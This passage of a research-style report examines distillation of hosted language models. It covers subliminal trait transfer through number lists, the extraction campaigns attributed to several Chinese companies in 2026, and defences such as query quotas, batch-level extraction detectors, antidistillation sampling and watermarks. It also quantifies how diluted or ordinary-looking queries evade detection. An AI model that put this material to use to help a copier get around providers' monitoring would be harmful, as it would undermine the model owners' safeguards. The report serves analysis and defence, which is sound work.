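Jahan and Sun conclude that medical skill transferred while safety did not, but their evidence that the skill transferred is weak. They report no scores on medical tests. On ordinary questions, the student's BERTScore similarity to the teacher was 0.416, lower than the untrained Llama model's 0.495. The cosine similarity of whole responses rose only from 0.320 to 0.348.

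Gudibande and colleagues saw the opposite change in safety. Their students became less toxic as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, because they learned to refuse requests the way ChatGPT does. Their training data included requests that ChatGPT had refused, whereas Jahan and Sun collected only answers to harmless questions. A student can learn refusals as a style, like lists and summaries, if the copied text contains them.

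Hasan's prompts included safety-sensitive ones, and the Qwen student made the same choice as its teacher between refusing and answering on 86.1% of test prompts after 500 queries and 87.6% after 4,000. The additional queries brought the student's wording closer to the teacher's but barely improved their agreement on when to refuse.

### Hidden traits

Under some conditions, a student can also acquire a trait that the copied text never mentions. Cloud and colleagues named this subliminal learning in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe the usual procedure in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). Researchers instruct a teacher to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but numbers and train a student on the rest. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

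*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which teacher and student are the same model apart from the teacher's instruction, and the student trains on 10,000 of the teacher's outputs. Many copiers could easily collect that many, but they usually don't have access to the shared starting model. Cloud and colleagues' attempts to pass traits between different models mostly failed.

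Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile even within one model. It depends on the rank of the LoRA adapter, written r. The adapter changes a weight matrix W₀ to

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

where B has r columns, A has r rows and α sets the size of the change. A higher rank lets training change the matrix in more independent directions. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the one for eagles at rank 64, while a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank. With training of all the weights, the effect disappeared.

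The result also depended on the instruction that opened the conversation. Before training, a Qwen student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favourite animals. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers when the conversation began with the same standard instruction as in training, and in 12.9% without that instruction.

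The title's claim that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA may be too broad. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models they trained through OpenAI's service, whose training method OpenAI does not disclose. Nief and colleagues could test only open models and found no effect in Llama 3.1. Their result still matters to copiers, who often use LoRA. Liu and colleagues used it at rank 16, and Jahan and Sun at rank 8.

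Ordinary prose may pass traits between a wider range of models than numbers do. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a study from the same year in which natural-language text passed a trait between models with different architectures. This is closer to the situation of someone copying a hosted model, who trains on ordinary answers and usually uses a student from another developer. Detecting such transfer may take a broad set of questions. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student can gain more of a related trait than of the one its teacher had, so a test for the teacher's trait alone could miss the change.

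## What a query limit costs compared with unrestricted distillation

A copy can fall short of its teacher because the copier had too little access or because the student is small. Distillation by a model's owner helps separate these causes, since the owner has the weights and no query limit. Even with that access, the Llama student of Ryskulov and colleagues ended up about nine points behind its teacher on MMLU and further behind on GSM8K.

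### What the owner can read

The teacher's owner can get a full probability distribution at every position in a text, so one pass over 8,192 tokens gives the student 8,192 distributions to learn from. How much this helps varies between studies. In the experiment by Nie and colleagues, full logits transferred far more mathematical skill than top-k log-probabilities. The OLMo-2 students, however, did no better with logits than with text.

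The owner can also read the vectors between the teacher's layers and add a loss term that grows as the student's vectors differ from them, so the student learns from the teacher's intermediate results as well as its output. When Ryskulov and colleagues added such a term to the logit loss, the MMLU score rose by 0.7 points and the GSM8K score by 1.6. Chance could explain much of the GSM8K gain, because the test has only 1,319 questions and each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

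Unlimited prompts probably help a copier more than access to hidden vectors, at least when the copier starts with very little data. Under the distillation law of Busbridge and colleagues, a small student gains little from data beyond a few billion tokens, but a copier with a few million tokens is far below that point.

An outsider does have one advantage, because somebody else has already paid to train the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that training a teacher just to produce a single student is not worthwhile, because ordinary training makes better use of the same computation.

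### Scoring the student's own text

The owner's other advantage is on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores text the student wrote. The student therefore gets feedback on its own mistakes. *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (2026) notes that text the teacher wrote does not contain these mistakes.

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out the usual procedure. The student writes an answer, and both models compute their next-token probabilities at each position in it. Training then lowers the reverse KL divergence,

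KL(q‖p) = Σ qᵢ · ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

where q is the student's distribution and p is the teacher's. The sum weights each token by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. The cheapest version looks only at the token the student wrote and computes ln q − ln p for it.

In the vet example, the student gives "car" a probability of 0.117 and the teacher gives it 0.016. Writing "car" is the student's typical mistake, and it gets the largest penalty, ln(0.117/0.016), or about 2. The penalty is 0 for "cat" and −2 for "dog", which is a reward. The average penalty, weighted by how often the student writes each word, is the reverse KL divergence, 0.203 nats.

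Alibaba trained small Qwen3 models this way, with a larger Qwen3 model as the teacher. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), this took about a tenth of the GPU hours that reinforcement learning needed and gave better results. McKay, in *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models*, gives the figures as 1,800 hours for distillation and 17,920 for reinforcement learning but credits them to another company, Thinking Machines Lab; they appear to be Qwen3's. Distillation needs fewer hours because the teacher scores every token, while reinforcement learning gives a single reward for the whole attempt.

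That comparison measures computation, not queries. Reinforcement learning needs no teacher, so an outsider whose problems have checkable answers can get some of the same benefit by using more GPU time. This doesn't work for open-ended requests, because no program can check the answers.

On-policy distillation also requires heavy use of the teacher. *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection* (2026) calls it resource-intensive and hard to scale because the student must keep writing new answers for the teacher to score. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) reports that scoring a fixed set of student answers often works better than collecting new ones throughout training. This reduces the number of calls, but the copier still needs the teacher's probability for every token the student wrote. With an API that returns log-probabilities only for the next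 token, a 500-token answer would take 500 calls, and a budget of 10,000 queries would cover 20 answers.

Several developers now use on-policy distillation to combine models instead of shrinking them. DeepSeek trained a separate expert for each domain, then trained DeepSeek-V4 to learn from all of them using text it generated itself. NVIDIA used more than ten specialised teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Hugging Face notes that these teachers are usually the same size as the student. An outsider can query only the finished model, not its teachers.

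### Counting the tokens

A model with 81 million parameters, about the size of the teacher that Gharami and colleagues copied, would need 1.62 billion training tokens under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Ten thousand answers of 500 tokens each provide five million tokens, which is 0.3% of that amount and would be enough for a model with 250,000 parameters under the same rule.

| Data | Tokens | Multiple of the copier's five million |
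|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per parameter, 81 million parameters | 1.62 billion | 324 |
| Distilling DeepSeek-R1 into smaller models | about 4 billion | 800 |
| 16 million exchanges of 500 tokens | 8 billion | 1,600 |
| Fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model | 20 billion | 4,000 |
| NVIDIA's Minitron students of Llama | 94 billion | 18,800 |
| Google's Gemma 2, about two billion parameters | 2 trillion | 400,000 |

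The R1 figure is an estimate from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Google's technical report on Gemma 2 also gives eight trillion tokens for the nine-billion-parameter student. The published measure of Qwen3's distillation is GPU hours, not tokens.

These totals cover different kinds of data. The Minitron and Gemma students read existing text while the teacher supplied probabilities for it, which costs an owner far less than having the teacher write trillions of tokens. R1's students trained on text that R1 had written, which is much more like the data a copier gets. The 20-token rule applies to models that start from random weights, so the 0.3% figure does not mean that a pretrained student can acquire only 0.3% of the data it needs.

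### Why a narrow skill costs less to copy

DeepSeek trained Qwen student models of several sizes on text generated by R1. Epoch AI compares them on AIME and MATH, two sets of math competition problems, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. R1 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, out of a much larger total.

| Model | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
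| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The seven-billion-parameter student is within five points of R1 on MATH but 22 points behind on GPQA. A narrow subject does not guarantee a small gap, since the same student is 24 points behind on AIME, where the math problems are harder.

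Many mathematical problems share methods, so a worked solution to one helps with many others. A pretrained student has also already learned most of these methods. Once it can solve some problems, it can practise on more without further queries, because a program can check the answers.

Facts don't generalise this way, so an answer about one drug's side effects reveals little about another's. Suppose a teacher has stored ten million separate facts and each answer contains ten that the copier hasn't seen. After 10,000 queries, the copier has seen 1% of the facts. Natural answers would repeat facts and cover fewer, and the student would still have to retain the facts it was trained on.

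Small models that excel at mathematics fit this account. Raschka's *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training* reports that a three-billion-parameter model scored 94.3 on AIME 2026 but 70.2 on GPQA's hardest subset, where several larger models scored above 80. Its developers combined several training methods without publishing the effect of each, so the result shows what a small model can learn but not how much distillation contributed. Epoch AI also notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it assumes are distilled, often do worse on tasks that depend on recalling facts, although human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time.

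In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic reports that distilling a leading model can bring a student closer to dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking, even when the collected exchanges contain little about either. This could happen because better general reasoning helps the student use facts it has already learned. Anthropic gives no scores and does not describe the experiment, so the size of the effect is unknown.

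### The campaigns alleged in 2026

The largest known attempts to copy hosted models used thousands of times more queries than a 10,000-query limit allows. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September report on misuse named four more companies and gave much larger counts. All the figures in the table are minimums.

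| Company | February | September | Period of September count | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July | Reasoning, software engineering, long agent tasks |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | none given | – | Coding, tool use |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Reasoning, grading of answers |
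| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Reasoning, cybersecurity |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Coding sessions, judging of answers |

The September report also names a seventh company, SenseTime, but gives no count for it. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba used the data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. In an earlier letter to US senators and White House officials, Anthropic put Alibaba's total at nearly 29 million exchanges between April and June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. The later count covers some of the same period, so the two can't be added.

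The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, but many of these did not become training examples. Anthropic reports that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's replies. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. In its earlier campaign, DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. Such grades can serve as rewards for reinforcement learning, which gives an outsider a rough substitute for on-policy distillation, with one grade per answer instead of a score for every token.

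Other companies have reported smaller numbers. Google counted more than 100,000 prompts to Gemini, which would come to more than 50 million tokens at 500 per answer. OpenAI described a campaign that began on July 1 and reached 16,000 requests over two days later that month, according to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot and said they were trying to obtain its models' hidden reasoning.

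The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation in a joint advisory in September, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They list reasoning, software engineering, mathematics, customer service and legal work among the targets. They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement".

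Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The agencies list the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. Those two could have contributed only to later versions.

### How much the copied data contributed

China's government rejects the accusations. In July, after US officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said the accusations lacked any actual evidence and that many US companies had distilled Chinese models (China's Ministry of Commerce, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). In September, the ministry called the joint advisory groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation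 claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation (International Business Times UK, *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*).

The ministry's general denial does not address the account records that Anthropic describes, but Anthropic has not published those records. There is less evidence for a newer allegation, reported by The Information in October, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for their latest models. International Business Times UK points out that this allegation rests largely on anonymous sources and that nobody has published server logs or training data to support it.

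Anthropic can count the exchanges on its own servers but can't observe how well a rival's model would have done without them. The agencies infer that distillation is central from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which indicate effort more than results. Just Security likewise concludes that Chinese efficiency gains did not come from engineering alone, but it cites the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, so it adds no independent measurement.

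The AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimated the effect of the February campaigns in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which is plausible for long coding tasks, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with 8 billion at 500 tokens per exchange. Lambert thought this much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of training, though it was not a crucial factor in the companies' success. He considered the effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible, but Anthropic's September count for DeepSeek is 80 times as high, so that judgment needs updating.

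However, the benefit doesn't grow in proportion to the number of exchanges. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert puts typical fine-tuning sets at around a million prompts, and Alibaba's alleged total is 150 times that. Lambert expects copied answers to help most when a company enters a field where US models are far ahead, because they give the student a starting point. After that, the company still has to filter data and run extensive reinforcement learning, and Lambert thinks distillation is becoming less important as that stage grows.

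In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) goes further and calls the effect oversold. Beren, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that the big gains come from reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts, where another model's text doesn't help. DeepSeek showed in its R1 paper that this can work without starting from copied reasoning, although less efficiently. Beren has a stake in this, because Zyphra also trains on other models' output. Anthropic has a more direct stake, because it competes with the companies it accuses.

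Sources disagree most sharply about Kimi K3. The NSA, CISA and FBI state that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train it, while Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have had any effect. Moonshot released K3 on July 16, 2026, about five weeks after Fable 5 appeared. That would be enough time to collect answers and fine-tune on them, but not to train a large model from scratch. The only distillation case Anthropic mentions involving Fable or the related Mythos models is Zhipu's attempt on Fable. Anthropic reports that most of the requests Moonshot relayed went to Opus, an older line of models. The public evidence therefore favours Lambert on Fable 5, but how much Opus contributed to K3 is still unclear.

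The closest available estimate is Epoch AI's guess that distillation lets a company match the broad abilities of leading models with several times less computation, but probably not ten times less. The gap in computation between the leading US companies and their Chinese rivals was roughly tenfold. The saving can be much larger for single skills. The estimate rests partly on Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Olmo 3 also used other improvements, so Epoch AI treats the factor of six as an upper limit on distillation's contribution to that result.

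## How providers make copying cost more queries

A provider can make copying harder by allowing fewer queries, putting less information in each answer, altering the answers so that student models learn less from them, or making the copier more likely to be identified. It can't stop people from training on text it has already sent them.

### Limits and traffic monitoring

Libon and colleagues list the controls that providers apply outside the model, including usage quotas, rate limits, monitoring for coordinated activity, and legal action under the terms of service. A quota mainly slows copying. If a provider allowed each account 1,000 queries a day, one account could make 10,000 queries in ten days. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February would take one account 44 years, so large campaigns need many accounts. Anthropic counted about 24,000 accounts, which averaged roughly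 670 exchanges each. According to *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, providers detect copying mainly through signals such as IP addresses and request metadata. These signals can link thousands of accounts, but a small copier may use only one account.

Providers can also monitor the queries themselves. A single copying query usually looks ordinary, so Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, compare whole batches with normal traffic. A language model turns each query into a vector, and a function k rates the similarity of two vectors from 0 to 1. The detector then computes a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

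MMD² = (average k within the batch) + (average k within normal traffic) − 2 · (average k between the two)

If the batch resembles normal traffic, the three averages are about equal and the result is near zero. Suppose a batch contains only template questions about medicine. Their average similarity is 0.6 to one another and 0.25 to normal queries, while normal queries average 0.3 among themselves. The result is 0.6 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.4. The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing batches of normal traffic with each other, so it needs no examples of copying.

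With batches of 1,500 queries, the detector raised false alarms on 0.3% of normal batches and caught every batch that came entirely from a copier. It caught 94% of batches when a tenth of the queries came from a copier, and 59% when a twentieth did. It did much worse with smaller batches. On five of the 14 pairs of datasets, when a twentieth of the queries came from a copier, it caught 74% of batches of 1,500 but 1% of batches of 100, which contain only five copying queries.

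A thousand queries among a million others make up 0.1% of the traffic, far below the lowest share in these tests. Checking each account separately avoids this dilution, and the detector caught nearly all undiluted batches, even those of only 100 queries. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, a provider that checked a million normal accounts would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them. The rate could be higher in practice, because most of the normal traffic in the study came from single-task datasets, such as film reviews, and a general assistant receives much more varied requests.

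The benchmark by Liu and colleagues shows how much detection depends on where the queries come from. They split 1,000 queries from each of two copying methods into 20 batches of 50. The same detector caught all 20 batches from QEDKS, which built almost all its questions from three starting questions, using templates and follow-ups. It caught none from SeqKD, whose prompts came mostly from real chatbot conversations. An older detector, SEAT, caught all the QEDKS batches and one SeqKD batch. A third, PRADA, missed every QEDKS batch and raised a false alarm on one of the four normal batches. With only four normal batches, even a detector that raised no false alarms in this test could wrongly flag about half of normal batches in wider use.

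When prompts look ordinary, volume is therefore the main warning sign, and a few thousand queries may not be enough to stand out. Disguising unusual queries can make the student less accurate. When Liu, Guo and Dong made one method's queries more like normal traffic, detection at one-twentieth fell from 84% to 70%, but the student's accuracy at classifying film reviews also fell, from 76% to 67%.

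### Answers that teach badly

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change how the teacher picks its words so that its answers make worse training data. The provider doesn't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy. It first computes the gradient of the proxy's loss on a task such as school mathematics. It then makes a second copy of the proxy and moves its weights a tiny step, ε, along that gradient, which makes the copy slightly worse at the task. At each position in an answer, the provider compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token:

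Δ(token) = [ln p_worse(token) − ln p_proxy(token)] / ε

A positive Δ means that the worse copy gives the token a higher probability. For small steps, Δ also measures how much training on that token would raise the proxy's loss, because both quantities equal the inner product of the same two gradients. The teacher then samples from

p′(token) ∝ exp[ln p_teacher(token)/τ + λ · Δ(token)]

where λ sets the strength of the defence and τ is the sampling temperature. In the earlier vet example, the teacher's logits are 4 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and 0 for "car". If λ · Δ is −1, 0 and 2, the adjusted logits are 3, 2 and 2, and the probability of "car" rises from 1.6% to 21%. A student that trains on this text learns that vets examine cars, but honest users get the same text.

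Savani and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter teacher, a Qwen proxy and a Llama student, so the defence had to work on a student from a different family than the proxy. The defence could push the student's accuracy below its pre-distillation level while the teacher still scored about 70%. Raising the sampling temperature did the same only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%. Even at 70%, the defence can visibly damage the teacher's text. In one example, the reasoning about a painter's sales begins with stray words such as "fiber" and a refusal to help, followed by a correct solution.

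Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, propose a defence that is meant to cost honest users less. They train a small adapter that adjusts the teacher's logits, with penalties for moving far from the original probabilities. The proxy is needed only during training. They compared the two defences on GSM8K at four strengths, using the same teacher and student models as Savani and colleagues:

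| Strength | Teacher, antidistillation sampling | Student | Teacher, adapter | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | 89.7% | 61.0% | 89.7% | 55.5% |
| Second | 84.0% | 55.7% | 83.5% | 50.8% |
| Third | 78.9% | 50.4% | 79.2% | 47.3% |
| Strongest | 64.8% | 38.6% | 65.1% | 34.2% |

Moving antidistillation sampling from its mildest setting to its third lowered the teacher's accuracy by 10.8 points and the student's by 10.6, so honest users lost about as much accuracy as the copier. The adapter gave lower student scores at similar teacher accuracy. In repeated runs with the teacher at about 79–80%, the student averaged 47.7% with the adapter and 50.8% with antidistillation sampling. Making the adapter stronger also lowered the teacher's accuracy.

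The adapter's clearest advantage is speed. A batch of answers took 25.8 seconds with no defence, 31.5 seconds with the adapter and 89.2 seconds with antidistillation sampling. Antidistillation sampling took longer partly because its answers were longer, with about twice as many tokens per batch as with no defence, judging by the reported speeds. The extra tokens would also raise the cost of serving honest users. Dao and colleagues note that the adapter may depend on the choice of proxy, and that they tested only one way a copier might adapt to it. In that test, the student recovered part of the lost accuracy.

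### How the budget changes the result

Savani and colleagues' defence looks strongest when the copier asks each question once. In that case, it lowered student accuracy by about 40% and teacher accuracy by 20%. When Libon and colleagues allowed more queries for the same set of questions, the reduction in student accuracy shrank to a few percent at the defence's milder strengths. The most they allowed was about 21,000 queries, far fewer than in the campaigns alleged in 2026. Against a copier who can send queries on that scale, the defence is closer to a moderate increase in the number of queries needed than a barrier to copying.

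They also argue that a fair test should give the copier at least as many queries as an honest user needs to get correct answers from the weakened model. A stronger defence makes honest users send more queries, so adding a very tight query limit would hurt them further.

Liu and colleagues tested three defenses at 1,000 queries and found mostly small effects. The defenses were antidistillation sampling; DOGe, which retrains the teacher's output layer to make its text less useful to students; and Trace Rewriting, which has a model rewrite each answer before release. The table shows the change in the student's average accuracy, in percentage points, compared with training on unaltered answers.

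| Copying method | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.3 |
| QEDKS | −3.5 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| SODA | +0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |

Only the effect of antidistillation sampling on QEDKS clearly exceeds the likely noise. The QEDKS student's text similarity to the teacher also fell, from 0.142 to −0.074. The other results are weak evidence against the defences, because the SeqKD and SODA students learned so little from 1,000 queries that there was little learning to prevent.

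*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports a far larger effect. Students trained on rewritten reasoning scored about 10% on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, which is close to random guessing. The difference may be largely because reasoning gives a defence more material to spoil than answers to mostly everyday prompts do.

### Linking the answers of many accounts

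*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, by Diao and colleagues, makes answers more alike across accounts while leaving each account's answers statistically unchanged. A language model picks its tokens using random numbers, which are normally independent for every request. Under this defence, the provider groups queries by meaning and derives the random numbers from the group and the number of queries the account has already sent in it. One account still gets independent answers from the teacher's usual distribution. But if two accounts each send their first query in the same group, both answers come from the same random numbers and tend to be alike. If a hundred accounts sent identical prompts in the same order, they would collect only as many different answers as one account would.

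In their main language test, a large Qwen teacher answered ten wordings of each mathematics problem. A Llama student scored 43.6% on GSM8K before training, 73.4% after training on ordinary answers and 62.7% after training on linked ones. The defence therefore removed about a third of the gain. It removed about a quarter of the gain for a mathematics student on GSM8K and about 44% for a Qwen student on programming problems. (The paper's text gives larger reductions for GSM8K than its table supports.)

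The provider has to keep a count for each account and group, and researchers who legitimately use many accounts would get less varied answers. The defence should also be weaker when a copier's prompts cover many subjects, because fewer prompts fall into the same group. It does nothing against a copier with a single account, who gets the same quality and variety of answers as any honest user.

### Marks that identify a copy

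A provider can also try to prove afterwards that someone copied its model. It can hide a statistical mark in the teacher's text, for example by using a secret key to make some tokens slightly more likely. A student trained on enough of that text may learn the same bias, which the provider can test for.

Liu and colleagues tested three such marks with 1,000 queries. Two, ADFP and GINSEW, left essentially no signal in any student. The third, Radioactivity, gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the student had never seen marked text.

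| Copying method | p-value, trained on unmarked text | p-value, trained on marked text |
|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 0.355 | 0.324 |
| SODA | 0.028 | 0.177 |
| QEDKS | 0.000000026 | 0.000000025 |

In the QEDKS result, the student trained on unmarked text gave almost the same p-value as the student trained on marked text. The test was therefore responding to something other than the mark, even though the p-value looks like overwhelming proof on its own. A provider that relied on this test could accuse a developer whose model had never seen marked text.

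The benchmark also tested DuFFin, which checks how often a suspect model agrees with the teacher on multiple-choice questions and does not require a mark. It compared each of three copies with each of four models that had not been trained on the teacher's answers, and the copy scored higher in only two of the 12 comparisons. A Mistral model from another company agreed with the teacher more often than two of the copies did.

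*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* reports better results from instead comparing how much a model's loss on each candidate teacher's answers has fallen since an earlier version of that model. If the loss falls from 1.2 to 0.9 nats per token on one teacher's answers and from 1.1 to 1.0 on another's, the first teacher is more likely to be the source. In controlled tests with four candidates, the method identified the right teacher for all 19 students. In a separate test with a Qwen student, 32 training examples were enough to identify each of three teachers, so using few queries does not necessarily hide the source.

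Choosing the most likely of four teachers is easier than showing that copying took place. A stricter test for copying detected 13 of the 19 students. It detected all 12 whose teachers were reasoning models, but only one of the seven that had learned from a Llama model without long reasoning. When the researchers had only the final answers of DeepSeek's R1, they could no longer identify it as the teacher of models trained on its full reasoning. The method also requires the suspect model's logits and a suitable earlier version of that model, which a provider is unlikely to have if the copier keeps the model private.

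### The best options against a small budget

Withholding information is the defence best suited to copiers who make few queries, because it affects every query from the first and doesn't depend on recognising the copier. Zhang and colleagues found that hiding a teacher's reasoning can greatly reduce what a student learns, although reconstructed reasoning can recover much of the loss. The teacher's answers remain as accurate, but honest users can no longer check how the model reached them.

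A tight query quota protects broad abilities better than narrow ones, which take far fewer answers to copy. For narrow skills, providers can hide the model's reasoning steps, which makes each answer less useful to the copier. They can also monitor queries, which works best if the copier generates questions from templates. No published detector has been shown to reliably pick out prompts that look like ordinary homework questions from one account.
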